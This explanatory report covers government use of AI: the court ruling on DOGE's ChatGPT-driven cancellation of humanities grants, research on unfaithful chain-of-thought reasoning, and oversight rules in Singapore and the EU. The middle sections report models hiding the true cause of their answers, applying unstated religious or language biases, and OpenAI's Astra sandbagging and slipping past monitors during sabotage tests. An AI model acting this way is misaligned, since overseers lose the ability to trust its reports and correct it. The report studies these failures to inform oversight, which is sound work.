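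However, a reviewer would first have needed a definition of DEI. ChatGPT classed a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, as DEI because it concerned Black civil rights. Fox agreed, saying the film was "focused on a singular race". McDonald did not think the film was DEI. Without a definition, neither could show that the other was wrong. ChatGPT's answers in such cases were hard to verify because the question was vague, and a person's answers would have been just as hard to verify.

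More careful checking might not have saved many grants either. DOGE marked 1,057 grants as DEI, and a "yes" from ChatGPT was enough to get a grant cancelled. But DOGE also cancelled roughly 400 grants without that label and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" on the day they met, and McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate". If a reviewer had struck out the absurd labels, DOGE might have cancelled the same grants because they were awarded under Biden.

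McDonald comes closest to the human reviewer that oversight rules depend on. He read at least some of the explanations, saw that they were weak and objected before most of the notices went out. His review was useless because he lacked, or believed he lacked, the power to change the outcome.

### What the ruling decides

McMahon ruled for the grant recipients and the scholarly organisations on three grounds.

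The first was that DOGE lacked authority. Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the agency's chair, and no law gave any of it to DOGE. The president's orders directed DOGE to advise agency heads, and in another case the government had described DOGE's role as purely advisory. McMahon found that DOGE had nonetheless made the decisions.

She also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A government may choose its own message, but when it pays private people to express their own ideas, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes their views. DOGE had penalised projects for seeming to favour DEI and for their association with the previous administration.

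The last ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against treating people unequally because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. Fox's search terms and ChatGPT's explanations both singled out projects for being about Black, Jewish, Asian American or Indigenous people, or women. Fox testified that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT did not discriminate by race when it classified projects as DEI.

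The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers wholesale. She compared the government to a lawyer who files invented citations and blames the software. She held that an AI system's classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes when the government adopts them in its official actions.

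This is the ruling's main contribution to the law on AI, and it is narrow. The ruling stops officials from using a language model as an excuse, but it does not forbid them to use one, require a person to review each output, or set a standard for accuracy. McMahon considered the accuracy of the labels irrelevant, because cancelling a grant for its viewpoint is unlawful even if the label is correct. Perfect human review of ChatGPT's answers would therefore not have made these cancellations lawful.

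McMahon also left open the question that matters most to other agencies, which is whether cancelling grants in bulk, without looking at each one, is arbitrary and capricious and so breaches the duty of reasoned decision-making. The plaintiffs had argued that it was, but they had already won on other grounds, and it was doubtful whether her court could hear the claim. The ruling therefore does not settle whether an agency acts unreasonably if it relies on a 120-character answer to an undefined question. An agency head with proper authority, using a neutral criterion, could still defend such a process in court.

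### The remedy and the government's case

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the cancellation letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. She also permanently barred it from giving the cancellations any effect. On the day of the ruling, WTOP reported that it was unclear whether the government planned to appeal. Federal rules generally allow it 60 days to appeal. It is uncertain whether it did, so the ruling may not be final.

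The government would have serious arguments on appeal, and the best is probably that the case belonged in another court. Claims for money under a contract with the United States go to the Court of Federal Claims, and in 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that relied on this rule in disputes over cancelled grants. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, conceded that these orders appeared to prevent McMahon's court from hearing its claim that the grants were cancelled arbitrarily. McMahon held that the orders did not cover constitutional claims or claims that DOGE had acted without authority, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether they do.

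McDonald also testified that he was "the final decider". If he was, the finding that DOGE lacked authority would be hard to sustain, though the two constitutional findings could stand. McMahon rejected this testimony because McDonald's own email and the other documents contradicted it. She seems right on the evidence she describes, but she decided the case without a trial, and an appeals court might find that the conflict required one.

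The government defended the policy by arguing that voters had elected a president who wanted to spend less and fund different things. Federal rules do let agencies end some grants that no longer serve their priorities, to the extent the law allows. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set its own priorities for future grants. Cavanaugh testified that cutting the federal deficit from $2 trillion to close to zero was more important than preserving the recipients' income (ABC News, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*, 2026). The cancelled grants were worth somewhat more than $100 million, or about 0.005% of that deficit, so taking another month to read the applications would not have noticeably affected it.

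Cavanaugh's better reason for haste was that DOGE expected civil servants to delay the cuts. A new administration can reasonably worry about that. But the agency's staff had already rated the grants as asked, and DOGE could also have given them a deadline for reading the applications.

### What the records showed, and when

The government first gave the court a file of 27 documents. It was supposed to be the complete administrative record, the evidence and reasons on which a court judges an agency's decision. It did not show who had chosen which grants to cancel or by what criteria, and it contained nothing about ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the file was incomplete and let the plaintiffs seek more evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

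Fox and Cavanaugh testified in January 2026. On 6 March, 11 months after the cancellations, the plaintiffs filed a motion that revealed the ChatGPT process, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs. By then some of the grants would have ended anyway. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers, had a $60,000 fellowship for the calendar year 2025 and says it required her to take leave from teaching.

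In a preliminary decision in 2025, McMahon found the plaintiffs likely to win on free speech, but not on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. New emails and testimony showing who had made the decisions changed that result, and the plaintiffs won on both claims. ChatGPT's answers mattered most to the equal-protection claim, which the plaintiffs added later. The answers were a written record, project by project, of grants being counted as DEI because of the people they were about, and a court could read them without technical knowledge of language models.

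Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some evidence was lost. McMahon declined to penalise the government because the plaintiffs had won without the missing messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep them out of the lawsuit. ChatGPT's answers survived in the spreadsheets where Fox had copied them.

### Which duty would have exposed it sooner

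A rule that only required a log would have changed little. Fox's spreadsheet already recorded the descriptions and ChatGPT's answers, but it stayed inside the government for most of a year.

If the law had expressly required agencies to include prompts and outputs in the administrative record, the plaintiffs might have seen them in 2025. But the government already had to hand over everything the decision-makers had considered, and it failed to. A more specific rule would make leaving out prompts and outputs harder to excuse, though it would help only people who sue.

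Telling McDonald how DOGE had produced the explanations would have taken effect at an earlier stage. He testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel, so he might have objected more strongly if he had known. DOGE would probably still have overruled him again.

The most useful duty would have been to include the AI's answer in the notice to each recipient. In the first days of April 2025, the Boston Symphony Orchestra would have learned that the AI had classified its old tapes as DEI, and hundreds of scholars could have compared their letters. This would have exposed the method in days instead of 11 months, though it would not have prevented the cancellations. It would have taken almost no work, because each answer was one sentence long.

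A duty to disclose the use of AI would have to cover anyone who helps make the decision. In other litigation the government has argued that DOGE is a presidential advisory body, exempt from the freedom-of-information law that binds agencies. If the duty covered only agencies, NEH could truthfully have reported that its own staff had not used ChatGPT to choose which grants to cancel.

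## What can be checked when a model reasons or acts faster than people can follow

ChatGPT gave one sentence of explanation for each humanities grant it classified. Newer models can write pages of step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can expose mistakes, but experiments show that it often leaves out something that changed the answer. The critics are therefore right that officials cannot reliably retrace how a model reached its result. Officials can still check many results directly, as they would a sum or a quotation. They cannot check judgements about people this way, and an AI agent may finish its work before anyone has read any of its reasoning.

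### Why stated reasoning is a poor record

A model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the answer seems to follow from the reasoning. To test whether it does, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and recorded the answer the model gave at that point (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). If the answer stops changing early on, the remaining sentences probably justify a conclusion the model had already reached. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes another fault, in which the steps read smoothly but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

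Both faults are possible because a model generates each word of its reasoning through a vast number of calculations, and nothing guarantees that the words describe those calculations.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines and measures two distinct properties of stated reasoning, faithfulness and monitorability. Reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes the computation behind the answer. To test this, a second model reads the reasoning and answer for one case and predicts what the first model would answer in a slightly different case. Suppose the first model refuses a claim and its reasoning says that the claimant's income of $2,100 is over the $2,000 limit. If that is the real reason, the model should approve the same claim with an income of $1,900.

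A model's reasoning is monitorable if a reader can learn something specific about the model's behaviour from it. To test this, the researchers change the input in a way that alters the answer, then check whether a monitor that sees only the reasoning can detect the influence. Monitorability is the less demanding property and probably the more useful one for an agency, which may only need to know whether a forbidden factor influenced the answer.

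### Planting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used planted hints to test 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed the answer. Another put a fake answer key in the data attached to the question. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young assumed the hint was the cause. He then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint.

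The written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the hint was acknowledged in the reasoning for 70% of them. Anyone relying on the reasoning would have missed the real cause of the other 30%. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models, with no clear link to model size.

An earlier test by Chen and colleagues found much lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 75% for DeepSeek-R1. He suggests the results differ because his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed in the meantime. An agency therefore can't assume that a published rate for one model applies to its own system.

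The method of judging also matters. Young used a second method that accepted any reasoning containing certain phrases, such as "professor said", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
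| An answer key attached to the question gives it | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without authorisation | 79% | 88% |

The gap is widest for the professor, probably because the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often gave other reasons for the answer. An official reading a model's reasoning about a benefit claim could likewise see a factor mentioned without learning whether it decided the case.

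A rough keyword count found the hint in about 88% of the models' reasoning texts but only 29% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks that models suppress the information in their answers. The instruction to select exactly one answer may also explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, officials who see only a model's answer have less information to check than those who can also read its reasoning.

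### A true statement that hides the reason

Models also produce misleading reasoning when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% among models in commercial use but was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering. Someone who saw just one of the two answers might find nothing wrong with the argument.

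The experiment closest to government casework concerns loans, job applications and university admissions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that changed a model's decisions but rarely appeared in its reasons. They had one model read a few applications and suggest factors that might matter. They then produced two versions of each application that differed, as far as possible, in only one factor, and compared the decisions. They counted a factor as unstated if it made a statistically significant difference and the model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

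Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the applicant's debts as too high in the first case and as outweighed by a good credit record in the second. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed.

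An official who checked the debt figures against the file would have found them correct in both applications. Verifying every stated fact would not have exposed the problem, because the false part was the implied claim that the debts had decided the matter. Reading one application more carefully would not have helped much either, because the effect shows only when someone compares many pairs, which is a job for an audit of the system.

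Unstated factors of this kind influenced all seven models the researchers tested. Wherever sex or ethnicity had an unstated effect, it favoured women and minority applicants. One version of Google's Gemma model approved loans 4.8 percentage points more often when the application suggested that the applicant spoke English well, and 4.4 points more often when its tone was formal. A benefits office using a model with a similar tendency could disadvantage claimants who struggle with written English while giving each of them a sensible financial reason.

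The loan applications were synthetic, and rewriting an application to change one factor can accidentally change something else. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors for reasons like this. Some unstated factors may also be legitimate grounds for a decision. But the method probably misses some effects. When the researchers deliberately gave a model hidden biases, the method detected 85% of them.

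Stated reasoning is still useful. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an argument that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve sufficiently complex tasks, which makes the text more informative for those tasks. An official who reads that the model applied last year's income limit has found something worth correcting, even if the rest of the text is not a faithful record of how the model reached its decision. Finding no mistake in the reasoning, however, is much weaker evidence that the decision is sound.

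### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds evidence of unfaithful reasoning even in the most advanced public models, though internal evaluations show some improvement as models become more powerful. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

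OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to show signs of its own misbehaviour there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

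The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage saying that OpenAI's standard evaluations also show a decline.

A benefits office has no reason to tell a model to hide its reasoning, so the tests of evasion have limited relevance to its work. The trend toward less readable reasoning matters more, because an agency that relies on reading a model's reasoning could lose much of the benefit of its review when the supplier replaces the model. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), some experts fear that Astra's reported design will encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,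 urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Until one exists, an agency would have to test each new version itself or rely on what the developer discloses.

### When the result can be checked by itself

In mathematics, a proof can be checked without following the reasoning that led a model to it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI-generated results on ten long-standing problems, including one about how densely equal spheres can be packed in high-dimensional spaces. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, and people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. The model then rewrote each proof in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check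 proofs.

Lean is a programming language for proofs. A computer checks whether each step follows from the previous ones, and rejects the proof if one does not. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but Quartz (2026) reported that the ten proofs contained no such gaps. People can therefore know that the formal steps are valid without working through the 249-page manuscript or the model's reasoning.

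Six months earlier, OpenAI had published attempts at ten other research problems but did not present them as machine-checked proofs. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish whether they were correct without expert review. No mathematician could follow the internal workings of the models that produced either set, but the later proofs were easier to verify because the model had written them in Lean.

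Lean establishes that a proof supports the formal statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the original problem. If the statement leaves out a condition, a valid proof may not solve that problem. This limit of machine checking also matters for government.

An agency could handle part of a benefit decision, such as an income calculation, in a similar way. Young describes a method that translates a question into a short program and lets a computer run it, so the program contains the reasoning. Anyone could rerun the program, and an official would need to confirm only that it used the right rule and the right figures. The method does not work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code.

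In a hypothetical case, a claimant with a young child quit her job after her employer moved her to evening shifts. She can receive unemployment benefit only if she had good cause to leave. The table shows what an official could check in a model's draft decision.

| Statement in the draft | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The shift change began on 3 March | Open the employer's letter | The letter may give the wrong date |
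| She earned $6,420 in the last quarter | Add up the payslips | A payslip may be missing |
| A 2019 appeal decision covers this situation | Look up the decision | A later decision may have changed the rule |
| Nothing else in the file matters | Read the file | The official may overlook something too |
| She did not have good cause to leave | Weigh the facts against the rule and earlier decisions | Another careful official may disagree |

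The first three checks take minutes, and the fourth takes as long as reading the file. A program can't check the last one the way Lean checks a proof, because the law does not define good cause precisely enough. An appeal body can overturn the decision, but it does so by making its own judgement, which it has the authority to impose.

The agency could replace the judgement with a formula, for example by accepting childcare as good cause only if the child is under six. A computer could then confirm that the system had applied the formula correctly. But the Arkansas algorithm that recorded "no foot problems" for an amputee may also have applied its rule correctly. Formal checking can spare people from checking each decision, but someone still has to judge whether the rule is right.

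### Using AI to help the checker

Researchers have proposed using other models to help people with checks that take too long. In one design, a second model writes a critique of the first model's output. In another, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Both designs aim to replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, if the critiquing model pointed to page 38 of the asylum interview, the caseworker could confirm in a minute that the summary had left out the brother's detention.

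The design works only if the critic notices the passage on page 38. If both models misread it, the caseworker gets no warning. In a debate, two models that make the same mistake about the law will have no reason to dispute it, so the person will hear two well-argued cases that both rely on it. Buying the second model from another company may reduce this risk but can't remove it, since different companies may train their models on much of the same text.

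In the loan experiment, the researchers asked eight models whether a piece of reasoning cited a given factor as a ground for the decision, and compared their answers with the consensus of two human readers on 100 samples. The best models matched the consensus 90% of the time, and the model used in the experiment matched it 84% of the time. That is good enough for screening, but deciding what a text cites is much easier than deciding whether a benefit claim is sound. Young's results also show that two automatic methods can give very different figures for the same texts.

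Such a screen could save a lot of time in the invented example from the arithmetic of checking, where 1,000 cases contain 50 errors and a 40-minute check catches 60% of them. Suppose an AI checker flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. If officials check only the 140 flagged cases, the work takes about 93 hours instead of 667. They catch 27 errors and leave 23, three more than if they checked every case.

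Now suppose the checker shares a weakness with the first model and flags only 20 of the 50 errors. Officials check 115 cases, catch 12 errors and leave 38. The agency would have trouble telling the two situations apart, because the number of flags falls only from 140 to 115. It could distinguish them by checking a random 300 of the unflagged cases, which would contain about two errors in the first situation and ten in the second. AI can therefore reduce the amount of human review considerably, but people still need to review some unflagged cases for the agency to know how well the AI finds errors.

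### Agents and the shortage of reviewers

An agent makes the shortage of time worse because it takes many actions to produce each result. If an agent takes 300 actions an hour and an official needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approving an hour of the agent's work takes the official two and a half hours. Approving every step would make the agent slower than a person for most purposes.

Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and leads on security at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back.

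Rojas would still give agents a minimal role and minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only in an agency that manages risk well and has analysed its networks. He also wants a "demilitarized zone", a section of the network that separates internal systems from the outside. The agency would monitor networks and tools continuously and follow "zero trust" principles, under which no user or program gets access just because it is already inside the network.

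Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. He favours humans in the loop and thinks AI poses a real threat to security. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the person who hands it over remains responsible for the consequences.

Neither argument settles the matter. Rojas shows that his department lacks reviewers, but not that reviewers are useless. The cuts behind the shortage were a political choice, and an agency without enough staff to supervise an agent could decide not to use one. His restrictions suit an IT department. They could stop an agent from opening a payroll database, but not from miscalculating farm subsidies it is allowed to process. Phogat is right that the agency stays responsible, but that does not give its officials time to check an agent's work. Both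 men were speaking about AI in general at a conference, and they may have had different tasks in mind.

The plan to have agents report back also has a weakness, because the model writes the report and can leave out anything it left out of its reasoning. If separate software logs which files the agent opened and what it changed, that log is better evidence of what the agent did, although it doesn't show why.

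### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. The framework accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It recommends reserving human approval for certain steps and relying on other controls for the rest. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

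IMDA suggests requiring approval before an agent takes high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law. It suggests the same for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. A benefits agent could then read the file and draft a letter without approval, but couldn't send a refusal until an official agreed. If three of the 300 actions in the example above need approval, and each approval takes five minutes, the official needs 15 minutes instead of two and a half hours.

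These checkpoints can miss earlier mistakes. The agent may have misread a payslip before it asks an official to approve a refusal. IMDA wants requests to be short and clear, because long logs are hard to understand. But an official who sees only a short request is like a caseworker who sees only a summary, so the request should link to the documents behind it. Agencies may also misjudge which steps are critical. Wrongly recording a claimant's form as missing may seem minor, because a clerk can correct the entry in seconds, but if nobody notices, the claimant may lose a month's rent.

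The second set of measures limits what an agent can do. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, making it follow a set procedure where one exists, and running risky tasks in a closed environment. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department that answers for it. As a rule, people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they have.

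Narrow permissions are the most dependable part of the framework because they limit the damage an agent can do even when no reviewer is watching. But they don't ensure that the permitted work is correct, since an agent allowed to update a claimant's income record can still enter the wrong income. IMDA also admits that current identity management systems don't easily handle agents that act for several people with different permissions or create other agents to help them.

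The third measure is monitoring. Software can raise an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access or repeats an action too often, statistical methods can pick out unusual behaviour, and other agents can watch for inconsistencies. For serious alerts, the system should halt the agent until a person has reviewed the alert. IMDA acknowledges that agents produce so many log entries that the important ones are hard to find in time.

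Alerts work best for sudden or unusual failures. Anomaly-detection software would not flag a system that has wrongly accused people of fraud at a steady rate since its first day, as Michigan's MiDAS might have done. To find such errors, an agency would need to compare the system's decisions with appeal outcomes or with cases that officials decide independently. Agents that monitor other agents, like AI critics, can also make the same errors as the systems they check.

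IMDA also suggests logging an agent's plan and reasoning so that its user can verify them, and training staff to recognise inconsistent reasoning. Both are worthwhile, but neither would have exposed the effect of religion on Claude's loan decisions, because the reasons looked consistent within each application.

IMDA's framework warns that people who approve actions may develop automation bias or alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many warnings stop paying attention. It recommends regular audits of their approvals. In May 2026, IMDA added advice to monitor how often people override agents and how quickly they respond. An official who approves 200 requests at four seconds each is almost certainly not reading them. Slower approvals don't prove that the official is reading, since a phone call could also explain the delay. Inserting a few requests that should be rejected would test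 more directly whether officials read what they approve.

An opinion piece in Digi.no, a Norwegian technology publication, presents Singapore's approach as an alternative to continuous approval. It argues that Norway should make organisations document that they have real control, not merely that a person is present, and that the most responsible choice is sometimes not to use AI. IMDA likewise accepts that some risk will remain after every precaution, and lets each organisation decide whether it is tolerable. If a benefits agency misjudges that risk, most of the harm falls on claimants, who had no say in the decision, whereas a company that misjudges it for its own stock orders bears much of the loss itself.

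## What the law requires: the European Union, France, Canada and the United States

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but the European Union, France, Canada and the United States have rules that bind public bodies. None of the four requires an official to reproduce an AI system's reasoning before acting on each output. France comes closest, but only for decisions in which no official takes part. EU rules call for officials who can interpret an output and override it, while Canada and the United States treat human review as one safeguard among several. None of the four specifies how many errors the review must catch. The EU has also postponed most of the duties it imposes until at least December 2027.

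### What the EU expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including those that assess whether people qualify for public benefits and those that help officials examine asylum claims. It does not list systems that draft regulations or sort consultation responses.

The duty of human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, falls first on the provider, the organisation that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

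- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

Nothing in this list requires an official to retrace how the system reached an output or to establish that the output is correct. The duty concerns what officials are able to do, and officials who can reject an output may still accept many incorrect ones. The Los Angeles caseworkers could reject any of the chatbot's suggestions, yet they missed most of its errors.

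Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time or access to the original file, two of the conditions that seem to have helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County. A court could read "necessary support" to include both, but the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

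The Act requires verification for one use, remote biometric identification, which includes picking out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The public bodies most likely to use face recognition may therefore be exempt from the Act's strictest form of review.

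It is also unclear how a regulator would test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. Without such a definition, an agency could try to comply by displaying a warning about automation bias. Planting errors and counting how many of them officials catch would be a better test, but Article 14 does not require it.

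### When the EU's duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment signed on 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The reasons given in the amendment are that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have cost too much. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, attributes the outcome to intense pressure from industry, Germany and sympathetic politicians.

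Many government systems have longer to comply. If a system intended for public authorities is in use before the new date, its provider and the authorities that use it have until 2 August 2030, unless someone significantly changes its design first. The 2030 deadline was in the original Act, but the postponement extends it to systems introduced during the extra 16 months. It also covers later copies of the same product, so a city that bought a benefits tool in 2029 would still have until August 2030 if the supplier had first sold that model in 2027 and had not changed its design.

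This matters especially for tools built on language models, because suppliers often replace the models. A new model might count as a significant change of design, and the duties would then start at once. The amendment does not settle how large a change has to be to count as significant.

Public bodies that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but under the amendment they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The Article 26 requirement that overseers be competent is one of the postponed duties.

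### Logs, assessments and the public register

Human oversight under Article 14 is only one of the Act's safeguards. The article describes it as a way to reduce risks, "in particular" those that remain after the other requirements, such as record-keeping, have been applied. The Act also has separate duties to assess and register systems.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, they must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for other systems, so the provider of a benefits tool could argue that a log of faults and version changes is enough, even if it does not show which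 output the official saw or whether the official changed it.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is short for a disputed decision. The public did not learn how DOGE had used ChatGPT on the humanities grants until 11 months after the grants were cancelled. An agency that kept its logs for the minimum period could have deleted them by then, unless a lawsuit had already required it to keep them.

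*Article 27* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most of the systems in Annex III. They must describe how they will use the system, who it could harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the result to the supervisory authority.

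Organisations that process personal data in risky ways already write a similar assessment under data protection law. The amendment lets them refer to that assessment wherever it meets the new duty. EDRi worries that this could narrow the new assessment to data protection risks. The concern is reasonable, since a data protection assessment may barely cover a faulty rule that cuts someone's home care. An agency that ignored other rights would still be breaking the law, because the earlier assessment counts only for the duties it already meets, but the authority might not notice unless it read the document closely.

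Under Article 49 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database. The entry includes a summary of the rights assessment. If the provider has not registered the system, the authority may not use it. The public can read most entries, but those on policing, migration, asylum and border control, which include some of the uses that can do people most harm, go into a restricted part of the database.

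A provider can also conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision and does not materially influence the outcome. An EU asylum agency could argue this about a tool that writes interview summaries, like the Home Office's, although an omission in a summary could easily influence the decision. If the argument succeeded, the duties on oversight, logs and rights assessments would not apply. The provider must still register the system and name the exemption it relies on, but the amendment removed the duty to publish a short summary of its grounds, which makes a doubtful claim harder for outsiders to challenge.

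The amendment makes it easier to run another kind of check, an audit for hidden bias. Such an audit, for example of how religion affects loan decisions, may need data on religion or ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The amendment lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, under tight conditions, if other data would not be enough. It adds no duty for deployers to look for bias.

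### What an explanation must contain

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on the output of a high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. The agency must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to explain how the system arrived at its output. An explanation such as "The system summarised your interview, and I refused the claim because of the contradictions in it" might be enough.

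It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The amendment postponed three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so the right formally applies. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and for older government systems an agency could cite the 2030 deadline. A claimant who asked for an explanation today could therefore expect the agency to dispute whether the right exists.

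The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and offers more for now. It restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based "solely" on automated processing, and it entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this information must contain. According to the CJEU's press release, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit standing was too low according to an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the firm had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment.

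The CJEU held that an explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the firm must explain the procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not use it. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

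The CJEU suggested that a firm could tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A benefits office might write, "With a monthly income of €1,900 instead of €2,100, you would have qualified." An agency that uses a language model can produce such a statement by rerunning the case with the lower income, ideally several times because the answer may vary. The judgment requires an account of the principles the firm actually applied, and rerunning the case is a more reliable guide to those than the model's stated reasoning. However, it reveals only the influence of the factors that someone thinks to change. If the lender changed only the loan applicant's debts, she would not learn that her religion also affected the result.

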